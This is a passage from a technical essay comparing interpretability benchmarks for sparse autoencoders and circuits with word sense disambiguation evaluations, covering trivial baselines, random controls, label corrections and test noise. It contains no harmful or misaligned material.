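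The rules did not require teams to enter every combination of model and task. Of the eleven combinations in the main results, the averaging team reported on three and the filtering team on nine. These gaps make an overall ranking difficult, as they did when WSD systems skipped items. Arad and colleagues point out that a missing result might only mean that a team ran out of memory or computing time before the deadline.

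In the causal variable track, the only team that entered added non-linear functions to DAS. The success rate for finding the variable for a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but warn that a sufficiently flexible method might find almost any variable, including one that the model does not use. Entrants can therefore raise their scores in ways that weaken the evidence that the model uses the variable, and the benchmark has no control that would detect this.

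### How much 50 questions can show

The multiple-choice task has only 50 private test items. If a method succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of an 80% success rate on 50 items is 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way. With 1,000 items, it would extend about 2.5 points.

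Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions where they differ matter. Suppose they differ on 10 of the 50. If one method wins six of these and the other four, the gap is 4 points, which could easily be chance. To pass a conventional significance test, one method would have to win nine of the ten, a gap of 16 points.

In the shared task, the non-linear method scored 81% on the position of the correct option in Llama, and DAS scored 77%. The calculation does not apply exactly to these scores, because they are averages over layers and several kinds of counterfactual. But averaging over layers does not add questions, and a 4-point difference on so few questions is weak evidence that the non-linear method is better.

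### Later results on MIB

The BlackboxNLP workshop does not seem to have repeated the competition in 2026. Its *Call for Papers* has no MIB shared task, but invites short papers that try to reproduce established interpretability results, and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models and datasets. The MIB leaderboard stayed open, and researchers have continued to test new methods on the benchmark. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a newer attribution method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two.

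In one comparison, CPR and CMD ranked two methods in opposite orders. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested a new method, JuntaLearner, against the one from *Matryoshka attribution* on twelve combinations of model and task. The older method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the intact model. On CMD, where lower is better, the reported totals average about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for the older method. If the test used MIB's standard circuit sizes, 0.92 is worse than the 0.75 that a method would score if its circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model.

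Unequal training can also make a new method look better than an older one. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a new method matched or beat the published DAS scores at its best layer in all but two cases in the main comparison. But the published DAS runs had used less data and training. With the same amount of data and training, the two methods performed about equally well.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had a similar experience with *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They first reported that standard SAEs had less absorption than other kinds, meaning that a general feature less often stayed off because a more specific one had taken over part of its role. After they improved the training, standard SAEs had the most absorption. They think the original SAEs had looked good because many of their features were never active.

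A fixed benchmark removes only some of this freedom. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that conclusions about circuits change 73% of the time when researchers make different but defensible choices in their analysis. The choice of metric mattered most, but standardising it lowered the rate by only 14 percentage points. Organisers who want comparable results would therefore have to fix several choices and justify them.

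### Prompts, averages and ordinary probes

MIB compares interpretability methods mainly with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also compares them with simpler methods for the same tasks. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model into mentioning that concept. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, taken from the published descriptions of SAE features, so the SAEs started with a feature labelled for every concept.

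For detection, a language model wrote passages with and without each concept. For the hardest negative examples, the researchers found ambiguous words related to the concept and asked for passages that used them in another sense. A method that responded to the word and ignored its meaning would lose points.

One of the simplest methods, the difference in means, was among the best at detection. It averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as a direction. The method detects the concept by measuring how far an activation extends in that direction, and steers the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations.

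For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1), or 1.5, while any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further on examples). SAEs were not competitive at either detection or steering.

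*Steering LLMs?*, a 2026 reply, suggests that poor labels were partly to blame. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features active on posts with a particular tag and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning.

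This is a real improvement, but prompting still scored higher. Its score also rose, perhaps because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the original descriptions. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so Jørgensen and Hansen compared the two methods on different material. They reasonably argue that prompting is hard to match because developers train models to follow instructions, but SAEs still have no advantage for someone who only wants to steer a model.

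In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page, and compared ordinary probes trained on a model's activations with SAE probes trained on a small selection of SAE features. They expected SAEs to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training examples.

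With many methods and 113 tasks, SAE probes were bound to perform best on some tasks. To avoid cherry-picking, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each task from a "quiver" of methods, as a practitioner might. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver improved results on separate test data. In ordinary conditions, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either.

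Validation data would have been misleading when the training data was mislabelled or the test examples changed, so in those cases the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. SAE probes again had no advantage, and often did worse when the test examples changed. SAEs seemed useful at first for finding faults in the datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results once the researchers put some effort into them.

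The quiver is a stricter test than Senseval's comparison with the most-frequent-sense baseline. A WSD system could beat that baseline and still add nothing to the systems people already had. A benchmark meant to guide practical decisions could report both a new method's score and how much the method improves the best existing set.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of baseline applies the same method to a different model. If researchers apply an SAE to a network with random weights, any score it gets must come from the method, the input text or the network's structure. One reason BlackboxNLP gave for its reproducibility track was that popular methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

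Karvonen and colleagues ran this control on Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter language model. SAEs trained on the finished model generally scored much higher than those trained on the same model with random initial weights, which suggests that most of their tests measure something the model learned. The exception was a test that removes the features for one category and checks whether this makes a probe for that category worse but not probes for other categories.

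This test may still be useful despite the exception. It measures changes in a probe's accuracy, and probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with, so Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly. The high-scoring descriptions that Gerasimov and colleagues got from a random GPT-2 are stronger evidence of a problem. A high score for descriptions should therefore be reported with the score from a random network, just as a WSD score should be reported with the most frequent sense baseline.

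### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Defenders of SAEs can object that these comparisons only test methods on concepts the researchers already know. MIB specifies the variable, AxBench supplies a description and the probing tasks come with labels. DAS, prompts and probes need that information, so an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model cannot train a probe for it. SAEs work without it, so the results are compatible with Barez and colleagues' advice to use SAEs mainly for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

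The reply is a persuasive reason to conclude less from the tests, but it does not explain all of the SAEs' poor results. If the problem were only a lack of labels, other methods that learn their units without labels should struggle too. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes one that did not, called MFA, which learns to divide the space of activations into regions. On MIB, MFA consistently improved on the other label-free methods, including SAEs, and it beat DAS at finding a city's continent. For Llama, it came within two points of DAS on the remaining variables. The results are on validation data, and the researchers still used labels to select among MFA's units, as MIB does for SAEs. But the results suggest that a method can learn its units without a list of concepts and still represent known concepts well.

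Claims about discovery also need their own evidence. Researchers often search an SAE by ranking its features by how closely their activity follows some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a feature more strongly associated with the behaviour need not have a larger effect when researchers intervene on it. The top-ranked feature could be a by-product of the behaviour and play little part in causing it. To test the defence directly, a benchmark would have to withhold the concept from the researchers, let them search, and then check whether they found it and whether changing it had the expected effect.

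## Scoring systems that find their own categories

Wilks had noticed that programs which group the uses of a word without a dictionary could not enter Senseval. In 2007 SemEval opened a competition for them. In this task, called word sense induction, a program sorts many sentences containing a word into clusters, ideally one for each sense. For *pike*, it should separate the fish from the weapons, but it does not have to name either. It may also find senses that a dictionary lacks. *Evaluating Word Sense Induction and Disambiguation Methods* (Klapaftis and Manandhar, 2013) gives the example of *snood*, which WordNet lists only as a net for the hair, although it is also a video game.

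The organisers of *Semeval-2007 Task 02* (Agirre and Soroa, 2007) took their gold standard from sentences that annotators had already labelled with OntoNotes senses. They compared the programs' clusters with these senses, and also translated the clusters into senses so that they could score the programs as in ordinary WSD. They had considered asking people to judge the clusters directly, but decided against it because every new run would need new judgments, and because it is hard to tell from a short list of associated words which use a cluster stands for.

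### Comparing clusters with senses

The 2007 comparison matched each sense to its best cluster and ignored how the program had grouped the remaining sentences. Klapaftis and Manandhar show that two groupings can both score 0.714 even though one mixes fewer senses in each cluster. Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues (2010) therefore used two other measures for that year's competition, *SemEval-2010 Task 14*.

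V-measure combines homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains mostly one sense, with completeness, which is high when most uses of a sense are in the same cluster:

*h* = 1 − *H*(*S*|*K*) / *H*(*S*)

*c* = 1 − *H*(*K*|*S*) / *H*(*K*)

*V* = 2*hc* / (*h* + *c*)

*H*(*S*) is the entropy of the senses, and *H*(*S*|*K*) is their average entropy within a cluster. *H*(*K*) and *H*(*K*|*S*) are the same quantities with senses and clusters swapped.

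The paired F-score is calculated over pairs of sentences. Precision is the share of the pairs grouped by a program that belong together, and recall is the share of the pairs that belong together that the program groups. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, as in F1.

Suppose that ten sentences contain *pike*, seven about fish and three about weapons. A program puts six fish sentences and one weapon sentence in one cluster, and two weapon sentences and one fish sentence in another. The table compares the program's grouping with two that can be made without reading the sentences.

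| Grouping | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's two clusters | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| One cluster per sentence | 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0 |
| One cluster for everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The program has sorted eight of the ten sentences sensibly, yet it comes second on both measures. The single cluster contains 45 pairs, of which 24 belong together (21 pairs of fish and 3 of weapons), so its precision is 0.53 and its recall is 1. This precision rises as one sense becomes more dominant.

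With one cluster per sentence, homogeneity is perfect because no cluster can mix senses. Completeness is *H*(*S*) / log₂ *N* for *N* sentences, which stays above zero and falls very slowly as *N* grows. Even with 1,000 sentences and the same proportions of senses, this grouping would have a V-measure of about 0.16.

### The trivial answers in 2010

Five teams entered 26 systems in the 2010 competition. The systems learned their clusters from about 880,000 passages, each containing one of 100 test words, then assigned 8,915 new sentences to those clusters. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The row for one cluster per sentence comes from a later analysis by Klapaftis and Manandhar.

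| Grouping | Clusters per word | V-measure | Paired F-score | Score after mapping to senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per sentence | 89.15 | 31.7 | 0.09 | Not defined |
| Hermit | 10.78 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 58.3 |
| UoY | 11.54 | 15.7 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| Random, ten clusters | 9.71 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap | 1.02 | 0 | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| One cluster for everything | 1 | 0 | 63.5 | 58.7 |

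Putting all of a word's sentences in one cluster earned a higher paired F-score than any of the 26 systems. The closest system averaged 1.02 clusters per word, so its answer was almost the same. On V-measure, putting each sentence in its own cluster scored nearly twice as high as Hermit, the best system on that measure. One team also submitted random groupings as controls. The version with ten clusters ranked sixth of the 26 on V-measure and last on paired F-score.

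Manandhar and colleagues concluded that the field lacked unbiased measures for comparing clusters. Klapaftis and Manandhar later tried B-cubed, which calculates precision and recall for each sentence and then averages them. It ranked the leading systems in the same order as the paired F-score, and putting every sentence in a single cluster again scored highest.

### Mapping clusters to senses

In the other scoring method, the organisers use part of the labelled data to count how often each sense occurs in each cluster. They use these counts to translate clusters into senses, then score the result on the remaining sentences. A program can therefore produce more clusters than there are senses without losing points for it. If it puts every sentence in one cluster, it scores the same as the baseline that always picks the most frequent sense. A program that gives each sentence its own cluster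 gets no score, because none of the clusters used for the counts appear in the remaining sentences.

The labels themselves contribute to the score. In 2007 the best system scored 81.6% and the most frequent sense baseline 78.7%. Agirre and Soroa found that assigning sentences at random to two clusters scored 78.6%. Each random cluster contained mostly the most frequent sense, so the key mapped both clusters to that sense. The scores also depended on which sentences went into the key. When Agirre and Soroa divided the data again at random, one system rose from last to second among the five induction systems. The 2010 organisers responded by averaging scores over five random divisions.

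In 2010 about half the systems beat the baseline after mapping. Klapaftis and Manandhar then divided the words into three groups by how unevenly their senses were distributed. In the most even group, 17 systems beat the baseline, although one of these was a random grouping with three clusters. Only six did so in the most uneven group. UoY kept a lead of 3.5 to 4 points in all three groups, which is better evidence of skill than its overall score.

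### Several senses at once

The next competition, described in *SemEval-2013 Task 13* (Jurgens and Klapaftis, 2013), let annotators and systems give a sentence several weighted senses. It scored the resulting overlapping clusters with adapted versions of B-cubed and normalised mutual information. A trivial answer still scored highest on each measure. Putting each sentence in its own cluster scored 0.071 on mutual information, against 0.065 for the best system, and putting all sentences in one cluster scored 0.623 on B-cubed, against 0.483 for the best system.

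Jurgens and Klapaftis were more encouraged, because each trivial answer scored zero on the other measure while real systems scored above zero on both. This is a good reason to publish the two scores together, but 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1 is still a low score.

They also report that, on sentences with a single sense, induction systems beat the most frequent sense baseline once their clusters were mapped to senses. The best system scored 0.641 and the baseline 0.477. However, the baseline took its senses from SemCor, whereas the mapping came from the test collection itself. Putting every sentence in one cluster and applying the same mapping scored 0.569, so more than half of the best system's apparent lead came from the mapping.

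### Trivial dictionaries

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few dictionary entries it needs for each one. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a trivial dictionary with a separate entry for every activation. It reconstructs each activation perfectly with a single entry but explains nothing. This is the SAE equivalent of one cluster per sentence. Using the model's own neurons as the dictionary would also give perfect reconstruction, and two runs would always agree, but each activation would need many entries.

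Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting the bits needed to transmit an activation. If *L* of a dictionary's *D* entries are active and each coefficient takes *B* bits, the total is at most about

*L*(*B* + log₂ *D*)

For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per coefficient, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 neuron values would take 5,376. For the dictionary with one entry per activation, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but it appears to multiply 7 by log₂ *D*, which is about 1,999, where the formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but the gap is much smaller. The comparison favors the SAE by allowing it some reconstruction error, but it also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which would be enormous with an entry for every activation.

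Both extremes occur in practice. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the least sparse had features that resembled small fragments. The SAE that needed the fewest bits had learned pen strokes that several digits share. A benchmark that rewarded only sparsity would have given the highest score to the SAE that memorised whole digits.

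### Dictionaries that barely learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made baselines by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. In one, the dictionary entries stayed at random directions and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's directions stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the dictionary entries started at random directions and could move only if their cosine similarity to those directions stayed at least 0.8.

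The paper reports that its baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 on descriptions of features, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts in the model. The paper concludes that current measures cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. It supports this with artificial data, on which SAEs often reconstructed their input well but recovered the true features poorly.

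In the real-model results, reconstruction and editing scores still distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. The close matches came from the soft-frozen version, whose entries are not really random. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it, which leaves considerable room to learn. With fully random entries, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after normal training. Editing scores for another type were 0.57–0.62 with fully random entries, compared with 0.72–0.74 after normal training.

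Probing with a single feature was much worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones. In one comparison, an SAE with fully random entries scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues point out that when a test can choose from tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. As with the mapped clusters, part of the score comes from using the labels to make the choice. Untrained networks other than GPT-2 can also receive high-scoring descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that trained and untrained Pythia models often scored about the same.

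### Agreement expected by chance

A common test of SAEs is whether dictionaries trained with different random seeds agree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call for researchers to report this as standard. A simple score takes each entry in one dictionary, finds its highest cosine similarity to any entry in the other, and averages the results. A dictionary with many copies of one entry could score well, because every copy would match the same partner. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by matching entries one-to-one, as does *PhysSAE* (2026). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) separately reports the share of entries that are neither duplicated nor dead (effectively unused).

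Unrelated dictionaries have some similar entries by chance. For *D* random directions in *d* dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln *D* / *d*). That is about 0.33 for 1,024 entries in 128 dimensions, but 0.10 for 73,728 entries in 2,304 dimensions. An average best-match cosine of 0.35 would therefore be close to chance in the smaller space and well above it in the larger one.

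Two 2026 papers measure agreement against this chance level, which statisticians call a null. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the null mathematically, to within 0.03% of the values measured on random dictionaries. Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic with remainders. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data), when agreement between runs was still indistinguishable from chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. Resetting dead entries during training, a common fix, briefly raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but Liu attributes this to the training process and not to anything the SAEs had learned.

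In Liu's small transformer, the null was about 0.30 (0.73 / 2.44), so even identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times the null. SAEs on the larger Pythia 410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null, but this does not mean that they agreed more. Kappa's correction for chance would be easier to compare across models. For the small transformer, it gives (0.73 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.61.

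*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that reconstruction could seem to have converged while the entries' similarity was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training made the entries more similar, but agreement on when features were active and what they did improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction, similarity against the null, agreement on the activations of new data, and a test with known answers or a practical task.

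Beating a random control is only a minimum requirement. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes an intervention test with 15 SAEs. All of them beat a random direction of the same size, which scored 13.4%, but only two beat the difference in means. Changing only the seed moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points. With stronger interventions, the random direction reached 48%, so a benchmark would have to run the control at every strength it tests.

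## Reused test sets, wrong labels and measurement noise

A score can reflect faults in the benchmark as well as the quality of the system. Researchers look for these faults by keeping the system fixed and changing part of the test, such as its labels or random seed. They have recently audited the standard English WSD test sets and SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, this way.

### A plateau and three kinds of overfitting

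After 2017, most work on English WSD used the five test sets that Raganato and colleagues had merged. Scores rose quickly once systems used BERT, then more slowly. According to Philippov and colleagues, the best published results stayed between about 79% and 83% for years. BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, three systems from 2020 and 2021 that compare a sentence with dictionary definitions, had published scores of 79.0%, 80.7% and 82.0% when trained on SemCor alone.

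A field that reuses the same data for so long may overfit in several ways. Researchers may tune their systems to a familiar test set, which raises scores only on that set. Systems may rely too much on how often each sense occurs in SemCor, the training corpus nearly all of them share. They may also learn the annotators' mistakes and gain credit when the test labels contain the same mistakes.

The best check for tuning would be a new test set made in the same way as the old one, but the WSD audits relabelled old sentences. A rough calculation suggests that simple tuning could not have added much. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the best result. On 7,253 items the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 7,253), or 0.47 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.9 standard errors,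 or just under 0.9 points. Versions of a real system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain should be smaller, although it could grow larger over time if many teams built on each other's winning systems.

The same procedure inflates scores more on small test sets. On the 455 items of SemEval-2007, with a true accuracy of 75%, it would add nearly 4 points. Researchers often used this set to develop their systems, which is legitimate, but public tables still list its scores beside those of the other four test sets.

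### Two rounds of corrections

By 2022 the best systems had reached estimated human performance. In *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022) examined the errors of seven systems and found trivial mistakes no person would make. They argued against taking F1 scores at face value.

Maru and colleagues also released new test sets. One is an amended version of the standard collection. It corrects labels that a linguist judged wrong and omits SemEval-2007 and words with only one sense, leaving 4,917 items. Another, 42D, tests rare senses and senses that do not occur in the training data. A third, hardEN, contains only items that none of the systems they studied could solve.

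Those systems all score zero on hardEN by construction, so a new system that solves some of the items may be no better overall. An item that every system gets wrong is also more likely than most to have a wrong label, so the labels in a set like hardEN need especially careful checking.

Philippov and colleagues built lexEN from the amended collection. The three lexicographers reviewed the 363 items where GPT-5.5 most consistently disagreed with the label. A sense became the label if at least two of them chose it. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The other 56 items were unusable, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because no two lexicographers agreed.

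Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about talks over "the past week", the label specified a week starting on Sunday. Other items had no right answer. One sentence expresses a wish that political leaders were *mute*, but WordNet's only sense for the word was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

The researchers then scored each system's existing answers against all three sets of labels, using the 4,861 items left in lexEN. The large language models had chosen their answers from a list of WordNet senses in the prompt.

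| System | Original labels | Maru and colleagues' labels | lexEN labels | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +10.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | +6.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 | +3.1 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | −1.4 |
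| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | +2.7 |

SANDWiCH, a supervised system from 2025, has the highest score in the table with the original labels, but with lexEN's labels it is about ten points behind the three leading models. The best of those three is also different with each set of labels.

Philippov and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether the differences among the three were real. This method repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items, with replacement, and recalculates both systems' scores on that sample. GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.95. It led Gemini by 0.68 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.28. The second interval excludes zero, but the *p*-value of 0.03 is above the threshold of about 0.017 for three comparisons. The researchers therefore call the three statistically indistinguishable, but they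 may not be equally good, and a larger test might well separate GPT-5.5 from Gemini.

### What the lexEN reviewers did not see

Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5.5 to select the items favours language models, because every correction moved a label towards a sense that at least one leading model had chosen.

The effect on GPT-5.5's score is hard to separate from real improvement. Changing from Maru and colleagues' labels to lexEN's turned 190 of its wrong answers into right ones and only 5 right answers into wrong ones. But GPT-5.5 had already disagreed with nearly all the labels under review, so it had very few right answers to lose. The result for Claude Fable 5 is more persuasive because Anthropic released it after the selection. For that model, 177 changes were in its favour and 17 were against. Even so, it is not a fully independent check, because the leading models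 agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.79 on fine senses) than with the lexicographers (0.55) on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in lexEN.

The other 4,554 labels went unreviewed. Five model families that had no part in the selection unanimously disputed 16 of them, and at least four of the five disputed 51. This suggests that few obvious errors remain, but comparing labels with model answers cannot reveal errors that the models share with the annotators. Lexicographers could find these errors by checking a random sample. If they found none in 300 random items, the error rate would probably be below about 1%. They have already reviewed more than 300 items, and Philippov and colleagues intend to collect a random sample.

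The researchers also have a commercial interest in the results on broader senses. Glite, where most of them work, is building a dictionary for language learners, and its sense groups are part of the product. On the 307 items, the three leading models averaged 66.3% with fine senses and 87.0% with Glite's groups. With three public sets of broader senses, they averaged between 78.3% and 81.2%. Accuracy therefore improved with all four sets of broader senses, but it improved most with Glite's own. One of the three lexicographers is also a co-author, although she could not set a label without a second reviewer's agreement. The paper discloses both facts.

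### Mistakes learned from annotators

If supervised systems had learned the annotators' mistakes, correcting the test labels should help them less than it helps models not trained on SemCor for this task. The table fits this prediction, but differences in accuracy could also explain the result. A more accurate system should gain more from corrections because it more often gives the right answer where the old label was wrong.

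GPT-4o mini's results help separate the two explanations. It is less accurate than ConSeC on all three sets of labels, but its total gain is twice as large. The corrections by Maru and colleagues alone added 4.8 points to GPT-4o mini's score and 2.4 to ConSeC's. Those corrections came four years before lexEN, so GPT-5.5's role in selecting items cannot explain that difference.

The individual answers support the same conclusion. Under lexEN's corrected labels, 113 of ConSeC's wrong answers became right and 79 of its right answers became wrong. On those 79 items, ConSeC's answer had matched a label that the lexicographers rejected. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since people and programs may independently confuse two similar senses.

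SANDWiCH is the only system in the table whose score fell with each round of corrections. It may have learned annotators' mistakes from its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to the old test labels, but we can't tell which from the scores.

### Retraining older systems

SemCor itself may have held the older systems back. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that its text dates from the 1960s and that its labels cover only 22% of WordNet's concepts. It has no examples of *mouse* used for a computer device.

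Philippov and colleagues could not add missing senses to SemCor without adding text, but they could replace its labels. GPT-5.5 relabelled all 226,036 instances for $866 and disagreed with 21% of the original labels. No lexicographer checked the new labels, so the 21% is not an error rate. To evaluate them, the researchers retrained three older systems on the relabelled corpus, changed nothing else, and tested the systems on sentences outside SemCor.

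| System | Original test labels, before and after retraining | Maru and colleagues' labels, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 → 81.1 | 77.2 → 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 → 82.4 | 79.3 → 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 → 84.1 | 82.3 → 87.6 |

The gains on the original test labels are the strongest evidence that the new training labels are better. People wrote those test labels long before GPT-5.5 existed. If the retrained systems had only learned GPT-5.5's labeling tendencies, they should have agreed with the old test labels less often. Training on labels from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, also produced gains of 2.0 to 2.5 points on the same test.

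The experiment also shows that the older systems relied too much on common senses. GPT-5.5 chose WordNet's first sense for 68.1% of the instances, compared with 73.7% in the original SemCor. After retraining, the systems improved by 12 to 18 points on test items where the first sense was wrong, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. On 42D, the set of rare and unseen senses, BEM gained 23 points. So part of the systems' apparent reliance on common senses came from the annotators, who seem to have chosen the first sense too often, as Fernández-Amorós and colleagues had suspected.

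Language models could also favor the most frequent sense, because the standard prompt lists senses from most to least frequent. Philippov and colleagues tested this by shuffling the list. The score from always choosing the first sense fell from 61.6% to 25.2%, but five leading model configurations lost only 0.23 points on average, so they were not simply choosing the first sense listed. They may still have learned in training which senses are common, and shuffling cannot remove that.

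Wrong training labels explain only part of the plateau. The researchers also built Glite LENS, a version of BEM with newer components. On the original test labels, relabelling SemCor improved BEM by 3.4 points, the newer components improved it by 3.2, and both together improved it by 6.0. The researchers disclose that they used lexEN scores while developing Glite LENS. This is tuning to a test set, so they base their claims about Glite LENS on the original test labels.

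### Running SAEBench again with different seeds

SAE researchers cannot correct a benchmark in quite the same way, because they have no list of a model's true features. They can still check whether a test gives the same result when repeated. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored.

Two of these evaluations switch off SAE features and measure the effect on probes. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise professions from biased examples, such as only male professors and only female nurses. They then switch off the *N* features most closely associated with gender and test the probe on balanced examples. The score is

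(*A*(after) − *A*(before)) / (*A*(unbiased) − *A*(before))

where *A* is accuracy and the unbiased probe has learned from balanced examples. If accuracy rises from 60% to 72% and the unbiased probe reaches 90%, the score is 12/30, or 0.4. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the exception in SAEBench's random-network control, takes the damage to one category's own probe and subtracts the average damage to the other categories' probes.

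For the reseed test, Chanin ran every evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and changed only the random seed. Since the SAE was always the same, any variation came from the test. If the standard deviation of the five scores is *s*, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. With only five runs to estimate *s*, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The minimum reliable difference is therefore

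2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Descriptions of features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features switched off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

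The first row is a version of the probing test by Kantamneni and colleagues, and its scores are very steady. If one SAE scores 0.800 and another 0.810, the difference of 0.010 is above the threshold of 3.93 × 0.002, or 0.008, so it is probably real. For TPP the threshold is 3.93 × 0.021, or 0.083. If one SAE scored 0.094, another would have to score at least 0.177, nearly twice as much, for a single run of each to distinguish them.

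These thresholds are a rough guide for other SAEs, because the standard deviation differed by up to a factor of about two across the four SAEs Chanin tested. They also don't account for the variation from retraining an SAE.

### Scores that fall with training

Chanin next trained four quite different SAEs and ran the evaluations at 28 points during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when 500 features were switched off. TPP rose when only a few features were switched off, but SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 features. For one of these two, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens of training text, or about 0.09 over the whole run, which is three times the minimum reliable difference.

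A score that falls during training may still be accurate, because an SAE could get better at reconstruction while getting worse at separating concepts. But Chanin found other problems with SCR. For example, on artificial data with known features, SCR gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

This advice weakens one of SAEBench's main findings. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, performed best on SCR, TPP, absorption and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about something can be changed without changing others. Chanin's audit did not cover absorption, so that result is unaffected, but the SCR and TPP results are now much weaker evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

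### Telling similar SAEs apart

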